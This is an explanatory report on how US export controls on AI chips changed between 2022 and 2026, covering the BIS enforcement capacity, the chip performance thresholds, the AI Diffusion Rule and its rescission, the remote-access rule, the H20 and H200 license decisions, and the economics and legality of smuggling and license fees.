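# Changing US export rules for AI chips and their enforcement, 2022–2025

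## The 2022 and 2023 rules and the agency that enforces them

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain processors abroad, above all to China. Nvidia designs most of these processors, and developers use them by the thousand to train and run AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025 it extended them to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, which it formally withdrew in November 2026. Meanwhile, the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then allowed them again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200 there.

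Each rule change affected how much a smuggler could earn by getting a chip into China and what BIS's investigators had to find out to stop the smuggling.

### What BIS can do, and with how many people

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern commercial goods that also have military uses. Its basic tool is the license requirement, which prohibits sending a given item to a given place, user or use without BIS's permission. A separate license review policy sets how BIS treats applications. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS almost always refuses, under a "presumption of approval" it almost always agrees, and under "case-by-case" review it judges each application on stated conditions. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works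 for Congress.

A separate arm of BIS looks for violations. Its Office of Export Enforcement employs special agents to conduct criminal investigations. Analysts in another office screen transactions and run a small network of export control officers abroad. These officers conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. BIS can detain a suspicious shipment, fine a violator, take away its export privileges, or put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what exporters may send it.

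BIS cannot send anyone to prison, so its agents work with the Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal cases. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that this division matters most for overseas resellers, because BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm by itself, but an arrest requires an indictment and an extradition. The paper also describes the limits of an exporter's own liability. Many chips pass from Nvidia to server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, then to distributors, and then to a large number of scattered resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. If they see a red flag, or warning sign, in the transaction, they must inquire and may not deliberately avoid learning the answer. Beyond that,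 BIS is largely responsible for finding out where the chips went.

End-use checks depend on the host government's cooperation. On October 7, 2022, the day it released the first chip rule, BIS adopted a policy of nominating companies to its Unverified List if the host government had not scheduled a check within 60 days, and to the Entity List after 120 days. China's commerce ministry then scheduled far more checks, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024). BIS completed 116 checks on 99 entities there in fiscal 2023, out of a record 1,509 checks worldwide.

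BIS has a small staff for this work. The figures below come from its budget submissions, beginning with BIS (2023), except those for 2026 and 2027. Those come from the congressional testimony of Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the bureau, in *FY27 BIS Budget*. The 2025 figures include only a total for the whole bureau, inferred from the comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025).

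| Fiscal year (October to September) | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | Officers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $72.3m | 192 | – |
| 2023 | $85.8m | 247 | in nine locations |
| 2024 | $86.0m | 247 | in nine locations |
| 2025 | – (whole bureau: $191m, as in 2024) | – | 12 |
| 2026 | $122m | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (request) | $301m | 669 | 65 |

The positions include analysts and other staff as well as agents. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) puts the number of agents at about 150 in June 2025, and gives their average caseload as 23 on one page and 26 on another. Agents who do comparable work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handle six to ten cases each. BIS asked for 193 more agents for 2026, but its enforcement arm got only 52 more positions than it had in 2024, counting all job types. The 25 officials abroad in 2026 may not all be export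 control officers, since Kessler uses a broader phrase.

BIS's problems go beyond funding. GAO found that the bureau had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and could not show how it arrived at the staffing numbers it requested. The software agents use to manage their investigations dates from 2008.

### October 2022: two thresholds

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect for chips on October 21, 2022. At a public briefing that month, BIS (2022) explained the new goal behind it. In foundational technologies, the United States would try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over competitors instead of a relative advantage.

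A chip needed a license only if it reached thresholds for both computing power and interconnect speed. The computing threshold was 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The threshold for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Interconnect speed matters because large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links hold back the whole cluster. The license requirement applied to China, with a presumption of denial.

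Nvidia's A100 just met both thresholds, with a TPP of about 4,990 and a link speed of exactly 600. The newer H100 far exceeded them. Nvidia responded by selling China two variants, the A800 and the H800, which kept the computing power but cut the link speed to 400. A Chinese laboratory could therefore legally buy nearly the same chip, with slower links, from an ordinary dealer, and had little reason to pay a smuggler for the original.

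### October 2023: density, destination, ownership

BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect in mid-November. The rule dropped the interconnect test, so computing power alone could trigger the license requirement. The A800 and H800 now needed a license because they had the same TPP as the chips they were based on.

The rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that a chip falls under the main control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Its TPP and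 performance density are each more than three times the respective thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92.

The density limit keeps designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire the four back together. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a license. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get each one's TPP under 1,600. *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gave this kind of recombination as the reason for the new parameter and warned that many exporters had no engineers who could do the calculation. For some chips just below the main thresholds, BIS required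 exporters only to notify it and wait 25 days before shipping to China. Nvidia later designed the H20 to fit beneath the new limits.

An official can check a chip's speed and die area against a data sheet, but the rule's provisions on buyers are much harder to check.

In 2022 the license requirement covered only China, so a trader in Dubai or Hanoi could order H100s without a license and then illegally send them on to China. BIS cited reports of this kind of transit in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), and extended the license requirement to three of the EAR's country lists, Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes, including China). It set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for the others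 unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS therefore expected to approve most sales to buyers in the Gulf or Vietnam. It wanted a record of who was buying, which is useful only if somebody then establishes whether the chips stayed in the country. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were on none of the three lists, so exporters could ordinarily still ship H100s there without a license.

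The other gap was ownership. A Chinese company could lawfully buy and use H100s through a subsidiary in an unrestricted country, because the chips never entered China. The headquarters test ended this by requiring a license for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is. BIS's example, according to Gibson Dunn, was a Chinese cloud company that might train AI models at a data center abroad. Even if an inspector finds every chip where it should be, the sale may have been illegal, so BIS also has to trace the buyer's ownership through any holding companies. Gibson Dunn also notes that outside the listed countries the requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. The test's reach became less certain later, when BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced.

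### When smuggling pays

Diversion means moving a chip to a buyer, place or use for which nobody obtained the required license. It is a business, and a crude inequality captures most of its logic. A smuggler ships when

**chips moved × price premium − concealment costs > chance of detection × (penalty + value of seized goods)**

The price premium is what a restricted buyer pays per chip above the open-market price. Concealment costs cover shell companies, false paperwork, relabelling and middlemen.

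Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that a smuggler moves 1,000 chips with an open-market price of $30,000 each, or $30 million in all. The smuggler earns a premium of $15,000 a chip, or $15 million, and spends $3 million on concealment, which leaves $12 million. If the authorities detect the scheme, they seize the goods and impose a fine of twice their value, for a total loss of $90 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $9 million, so smuggling is still profitable. The break-even chance is a little over 13%. A shell company in Hong Kong that will never pay a fine would lose only the $30 million of goods, so the chance of detection would have to reach 40% to deter it.

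The real premiums seem to be about this size. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts resale prices at up to one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker's 4,800 chips cost $180 million and resold for $230 million, about $10,000 extra per chip. Another's roughly 2,000 chips cost $50 million and resold for $103 million, about $26,000 extra per chip. The inequality leaves out the risk of prison. The maximum terms in recent chip cases are ten years for smuggling and twenty for conspiracy or money laundering, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China, Trump's DOJ*, but they mainly deter people whom US marshals can arrest.

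A change in the rules can affect this calculation in several ways. Legal substitutes lower the premium. In the example, a premium of $10,000 instead of $15,000 leaves the smuggler with $7 million against an expected loss of $9 million, making the shipment unprofitable. Requiring licenses on more routes raises concealment costs, because each added route forces the smuggler to invent a better story or find another country. The chance of detection depends on staffing and on how hard the decisive fact is to check. The expected penalty depends on the statute and on how often penalties are imposed.

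By this reckoning, the 2023 rule discouraged smuggling in one way and encouraged it in others. It raised the cost of concealment by closing off the easy transit countries and foreign subsidiaries. But it also took the A800 and H800 off the Chinese market, which pushed the premium up. BIS's agents now had to check destination and ownership, which takes far longer than checking a data sheet, while the enforcement budget rose by $0.2 million. Epoch AI judges that the tightening increased the incentive to smuggle, and that seems right.

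### How much smuggling there was, and what BIS was working on

Few people tracked the number of smuggled AI chips at first. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, published its best guess that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, with the low thousands also plausible. It attributed the trade more to independent entrepreneurs than to state-backed networks, and expected it to grow.

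By June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had used open sources and a probabilistic model to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, according to the think tank's announcement, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). The model multiplies the number of vendors on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The vendor range of 38 to 150 is fairly well supported, because press investigations in 2024 had found between 70 and 100 sellers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips per vendor, which ranges from about 200 to 12,000, a factor of almost sixty.

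Epoch AI revised the 2024 figure upward in April 2026, to 169,000 chips with a 90% interval of 66,000 to 440,000. Its researchers also think that more of the chips were recent models. Measured in H100 equivalents, their median for 2024 is 159,000, against CNAS's 103,000, and their median for the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000. They made one estimate from the Chinese market, much as CNAS did, and a second from the export side by scaling up known allegations of diversion to account for undetected cases. The two estimates roughly agree, but this is limited reassurance because the market estimate uses inputs from CNAS and the export estimate depends on an assumed detection rate, with a median of 25%, that the researchers based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Still, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2024 is many times the guess for 2023. Ignorance in 2023 may explain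 some of that gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

At an illustrative $25,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, about forty times what BIS spent on enforcement that year.

BIS was focused mostly on other work, especially Russia. Russia had invaded Ukraine eight months before the first chip rule, and GAO found that BIS put its 2022 and 2023 budget increases mainly into the Russia controls and a new office for securing telecommunications supply chains. BIS began its account of fiscal 2023 with Russia, citing more than 865 contacts with US companies since the invasion, 525 detained shipments, and orders against Russian and Belarusian airlines. Emergency money for Ukraine even funded the officer's post in Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, and the officer's original task was to look for goods bound for Russia.

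BIS and the Justice Department worked together in a Disruptive Technology Strike Force, with teams across the country, to bring cases over the most sensitive exports. BIS's work with prosecutors led to 58 criminal convictions in fiscal 2022 and a record 67 in fiscal 2023. The examples BIS published involve aircraft parts for Iran, machine tools for Russia, photoresist chemicals for a Chinese company on the Entity List, and firearms. The largest civil penalty, $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate in April 2023, was for sales to Huawei. In its published accomplishments for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024, BIS named no case over smuggled AI chips. Much of the public evidence of chip smuggling in 2024 came from reporters who telephoned the sellers. Prosecutors announced charges against four people only in November 2025, over shipments that had begun in 2023.

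## The AI Diffusion Rule: issued, left unenforced and rescinded, 2025–2026

The 2023 rule left Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand open as transit routes to China. In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to close these routes by requiring export licenses worldwide. BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply.

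### Three tiers and a set of quotas

The worldwide requirement applied to the most powerful class of AI chips, which BIS defined by the same TPP and performance density thresholds it had used in 2023. BIS divided countries into three groups, which lawyers called tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered there could generally keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass them to prohibited users. The third tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. The second tier contained all other countries, about 150 of them, including India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Poland.

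BIS set quotas for the second tier in TPP. The table converts them to H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Authorized data-center company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Authorized data-center company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

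A buyer that stayed within the small-order limit needed no license. For larger orders, the seller had to apply for one, and BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its cap, then refuse. A government could double its cap, to roughly 100,000 high-end chips, by giving the United States security assurances, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

Companies building large data centers could apply for a separate authorization. If they met BIS's security requirements, they received their own allocation in each country that did not count against the country's cap. BIS set the allocations about a year behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. A company headquartered in the first tier could instead get one authorization to build almost anywhere outside the third tier. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in first-tier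 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

Besides controlling chip exports, the rule required a license to export the weights (learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models, starting with those trained on more than 10²⁶ operations.

### How the quotas would have affected smugglers

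BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. A worldwide license requirement would have left no uncontrolled countries. Before chips shipped in any large second-tier sale outside the data-center program, BIS would have received a purchase order showing the quantity and the buyer. The country caps would also have limited how many chips could accumulate in any one transit country. These measures would have made smuggling more expensive to conceal and more likely to be detected. They would not have reduced the price premium in China, because Chinese buyers would have gained no new legal supply.

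A smuggler could have abused the small-order exception by using ten shell companies to order up to 17,000 H100s a year without a license. BIS tried to prevent this by excluding sales through distributors and requiring each buyer to certify its total for the year. Exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. These measures would have given BIS a list of names and quantities, but a shell company can sign a false certificate, so verifying the buyers would still have required visits to their addresses.

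The quotas also drew objections for their complexity. *The Parting Blow*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, noted that India and the Solomon Islands had the same cap, and predicted a "compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS." The concern about BIS was serious, because the agency would have had to keep a running count of chips for about 150 countries and vet data-center companies with a total budget that had not grown since 2024.

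Foreign governments disliked their ranking. Poland, a NATO member, and Switzerland, a wealthy democracy, were both in the second tier. Companies there could still apply for large data-center allocations, so the country cap was less restrictive than it looked, but they needed US approval where a competitor in Germany could generally just sign a certificate.

### BIS stops enforcement before it starts

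On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind and replace it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS's reasons were that the rule burdened industry, "stifled American innovation" and offended countries that it relegated to second-tier status. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no timeline or details for the replacement. Another firm, Steptoe, saw an opportunity for countries outside the first tier to negotiate better access.

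An agency can announce in a press release that it will not enforce a rule, but it must publish a notice in the Federal Register to remove the rule. BIS did not publish one for 18 months, during which the text stayed in the regulations. Specialists described the rule's status differently. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) said that the Commerce Department had "initiated a rescission," while Crowell & Moring (2025) incorrectly told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule.

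BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. In another, BIS warned that Huawei had its Ascend AI chips made in violation of US export controls, so anyone who bought or used them risked violating the controls too. In the third, BIS told exporters how to avoid selling to smugglers and listed red flags, including a customer that started ordering advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls and a data center that could not show it had the power and cooling to run what it ordered. BIS also recommended checking whether a data center could run servers drawing more than 10 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025).

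A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. The check could expose a shell company that claims to be building a large data center in a small office. It would be less useful against a shell company that orders only 1,000 chips, which need little more than a megawatt.

By publishing red flags, BIS shifted much of the work of detection to exporters. Exporters already had to look into any warning sign they saw, and once BIS had published a list, they could hardly claim not to recognize one. WilmerHale reported that a senior BIS official said the bureau would seek larger penalties where red flags were present or the exporter had not done enough checking. Crowell & Moring advised clients that BIS might treat failure to update their policies as an aggravating factor.

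This approach requires much less work from BIS than reviewing license applications from most of the world, but it also gives BIS less information. When an exporter applies for a license, BIS learns of the sale before it happens. When exporters check customers themselves, they have a financial reason to approve them, and BIS may never learn of the sales they approve.

### How the headquarters test fell into doubt

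The non-enforcement policy also created doubt about the headquarters test, the 2023 restriction on sales to Chinese-owned buyers outside China. BIS originally put the test in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, where it covered both the most powerful chips and a weaker class, which the regulations label ".a" and ".b" respectively.

The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the .a chips into § 742.6, as part of the worldwide license requirement. This made no practical difference at first, because every buyer in a country such as Malaysia needed a license or an exception, whether or not it was Chinese-owned. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it told its staff not to enforce it. That left the test for the most powerful chips only in an unenforced rule, because the old provision no longer covered them.

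Suppose that in December 2025 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company ordered 1,000 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a data center in Malaysia.

If the headquarters test still applied, the seller had to find out who ultimately owned the subsidiary. Once it learned that the parent was Chinese, it needed a license, which BIS would almost certainly have refused. Selling without one would have been a violation even if the chips never left Malaysia.

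If the non-enforcement policy also covered the headquarters test, the seller had to consider only the destination. The 2023 rule required no license for Malaysia as a destination, so the sale could go ahead. The buyer would have paid no smuggler's premium and had no reason to hide its ownership. Perversely, the subsidiary would still have faced the headquarters test for a weaker chip but not for a Blackwell, because the .b chips had stayed in § 744.23. On either reading, sending the Blackwells on to China required a license.

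An anonymous paper drew attention to the gap in May 2026. On May 31, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), stating that the headquarters test had continued to apply. BIS reasoned that the test predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements did not affect it. A spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023," according to Quartz (2026).

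Some administration officials, however, feared that Chinese companies had been able to buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. On June 2, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced US chips reach Chinese companies through outdated export rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring read BIS's guidance as confirming that the 2023 requirement remained in force, but agreed that the May 2025 announcement had created uncertainty.

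BIS has the better argument about the text, because the regulations never stopped requiring a license for these sales, and a policy of not enforcing new requirements does not naturally extend to an old one. But BIS had moved the old requirement into the new rule, and for about a year it left open whether the policy covered that requirement. A company found to have sold Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary during that year will probably argue that it relied on BIS's announcement.

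Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. Reuters reported an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" from a single source. If that is right, the gap was comparable in scale to smuggling, which Epoch AI estimated at 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025. The chips that went through the gap are probably still running. BIS told legitimate data-center operators that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips.

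For new sales, exporters now have to trace a customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent, wherever the customer operates. In September 2025, BIS also tightened a separate ownership test by extending the restrictions on Entity List companies and certain other listed entities to their majority-owned affiliates. It suspended that rule for a year in November, during the US–China trade truce (BIS, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked this extension to the truce as well.

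### The replacement: five countries and remote access

The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The new rule is an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the new rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

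The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." US officials already suspected a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and monthly reports go to BIS, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without waiting for a license.

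The rule also restricts renting chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use it over the internet by paying the data center that owns it. A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or are owned by such companies. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s, less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. BIS will judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it set in 2023 for Chinese companies buying such chips.

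Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the threshold works. BIS counts data centers that share resources as a unified whole together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. An operator that starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold also needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. A Chinese company could apparently still avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

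The new rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule. It drops the worldwide license requirement and the country caps, so a buyer in Poland or Switzerland can order without a license if it has no Chinese parent and does not plan to rent Chinese companies computing power above the threshold. It also drops the controls on model weights. For the five named countries, it revives the Diffusion Rule's idea of making exporters report or seek approval before large numbers of chips build up in transit countries. BIS also kept a manufacturing exception from the old rule and its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

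BIS has fewer countries to monitor than it would have had under the Diffusion Rule, but the remote-access control requires it to establish who is using the chips, which is harder than checking where they are. An officer visiting a data center can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the export records. To identify the users, BIS needs customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, and it may have to work out whether a customer is training a language model or running an exempt recommender system. Most of that information belongs to the operator, often in a country where BIS cannot compel anyone to hand it over. Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements, which may persuade some governments to help.

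Operators already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS has also made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable." BIS describes the restrictions on remote access as "new," which should help an operator argue that it did not need a license for that access before November 2026. That argument would not help if the company that bought the chips had a Chinese parent, because BIS holds that such purchases have required a license since 2023.

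## From ban to paid licenses: the H20 and H200 decisions

While exporters were preparing for the Diffusion Rule, the government turned to the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a license.

### How the H20 fitted under the limits

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368 (296 × 8). It has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9. Both figures are well below the thresholds of the main control. The chip was shaped by the limits of the weaker .b class, for which BIS required notice before a sale to China. A chip fell into that class if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP was 32 points, or a little over 1%, below the first test's threshold, and its density was about 0.3 below the second's.

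Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text, and this often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the original H100. So although it had only 15% of the H100's TPP and was poor for training, it could run trained models very well.

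### Blocked in April, for sale in August

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell H20s to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS published no rule, because the EAR lets it impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying that company. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had left out.

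Nvidia first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but the charge was eventually $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the license requirement. At $12,000 to $15,000 a chip, that is roughly 300,000 to 400,000 chips, more than twice CNAS's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled in 2024.

In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses. In August BIS began issuing them, and Trump, who had asked for 20%, confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

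By then China had become the obstacle to sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 to answer questions about alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. It did not report how many chips it sold, but at the same prices the total would be about 3,000 to 4,000. The US government's 15% share would have come to about $7.5 million.

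### What happened to smuggling after April

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the H20 restriction. Its reporters relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most popular chip was the Blackwell-generation B200, and dealers also sold H100s and H200s. A rack of eight B200s sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $490,000), about 50% more than the US price. Nvidia replied that building data centers from smuggled parts was a losing proposition because it supports only authorized products.

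Every chip in the total was already illegal to sell to China without a license before the H20 ban in April. To tell whether the ban affected this trade, we would need to know how large the trade was beforehand. A billion dollars a quarter is $4 billion a year, close to the roughly $3.5 billion that CNAS's median estimate implies for 2024, and both figures are too uncertain for the difference to show an increase.

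Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smuggling grew a lot in 2025 as a whole, since 2024 accounts for only about a quarter of its total through the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. But the B200 was becoming widely available at about the time of the ban, and each one counts as more than two H100s. Chinese companies had also just bought several billion dollars' worth of H20s, so they had not run out of chips by May. The ban may well have pushed some buyers towards smugglers, as the inequality would predict. The Financial Times investigation is good evidence that large-scale smuggling continued, but weak evidence that the ban added to it.

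### The H200 decision and the January rule

On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced a case over smuggled H100s and H200s, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the United States received 25%. Blackwell chips would remain banned. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory, so the offer went far beyond restoring H20 sales.

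| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Limit in the January 2026 rule** | **below 21,000** | **below 6,500** |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It kept the license requirement, but for chips under both limits sold to buyers in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets a set of conditions.

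Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, and will not take foundry capacity away from chips of similar or greater power for US users. This is hard for Nvidia to promise because TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes.

BIS also caps export volume. The preamble describes the cap as 50% of the product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The binding text measures it in TPP instead of units, from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States until the date of the application. The two versions give the same answer for a single model, since every H200 has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to US users, it could export one million to China. A new chip designed only for China, as the H20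 was, would have a cap of zero.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the deal. It can test a sample from each batch.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the site's physical security and the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses. It must list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that, unless BIS agrees, nobody will share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not named in the license. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of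 its models, from publishing those of a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China and for shipments to China from anywhere but the United States. So a Chinese cloud company that applies to receive H200s in Beijing has a fair chance of approval, but its subsidiary in Malaysia can expect a refusal.

### How the government collects 25%

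The August deal was an understanding that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue after a sale. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

The government charges a customs duty on the H200. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to pass through the United States on the way to China because the January rule covers only exports from the United States. A presidential proclamation of January 14, 2026, imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the country, with exemptions for uses such as American data centers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the same route, with the chips inspected and charged import duty on US territory.

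On a $30,000 chip, the 15% deal would have yielded $4,500, and the tariff yields $7,500 if the chip's customs value equals its price. The timing also differs, because the importer owes the tariff when the chip arrives in the United States and pays it even if China later refuses to let the chip in.

### Can the government charge for a license?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied that clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the cargo's value. A genuine fee for a service would have had to match the exporter's use of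 the harbor.

A 15% share of revenue looks very much like the charge in that case, since it rises with the value of the goods and pays for nothing except permission. Nvidia agreed to it, but a company that cannot export without a license is in no position to decline. Defenders therefore have a weak case when they argue that the payment is voluntary and so not a tax, and that the statute bars only charges for handling an application, leaving the government free to negotiate the terms of approval.

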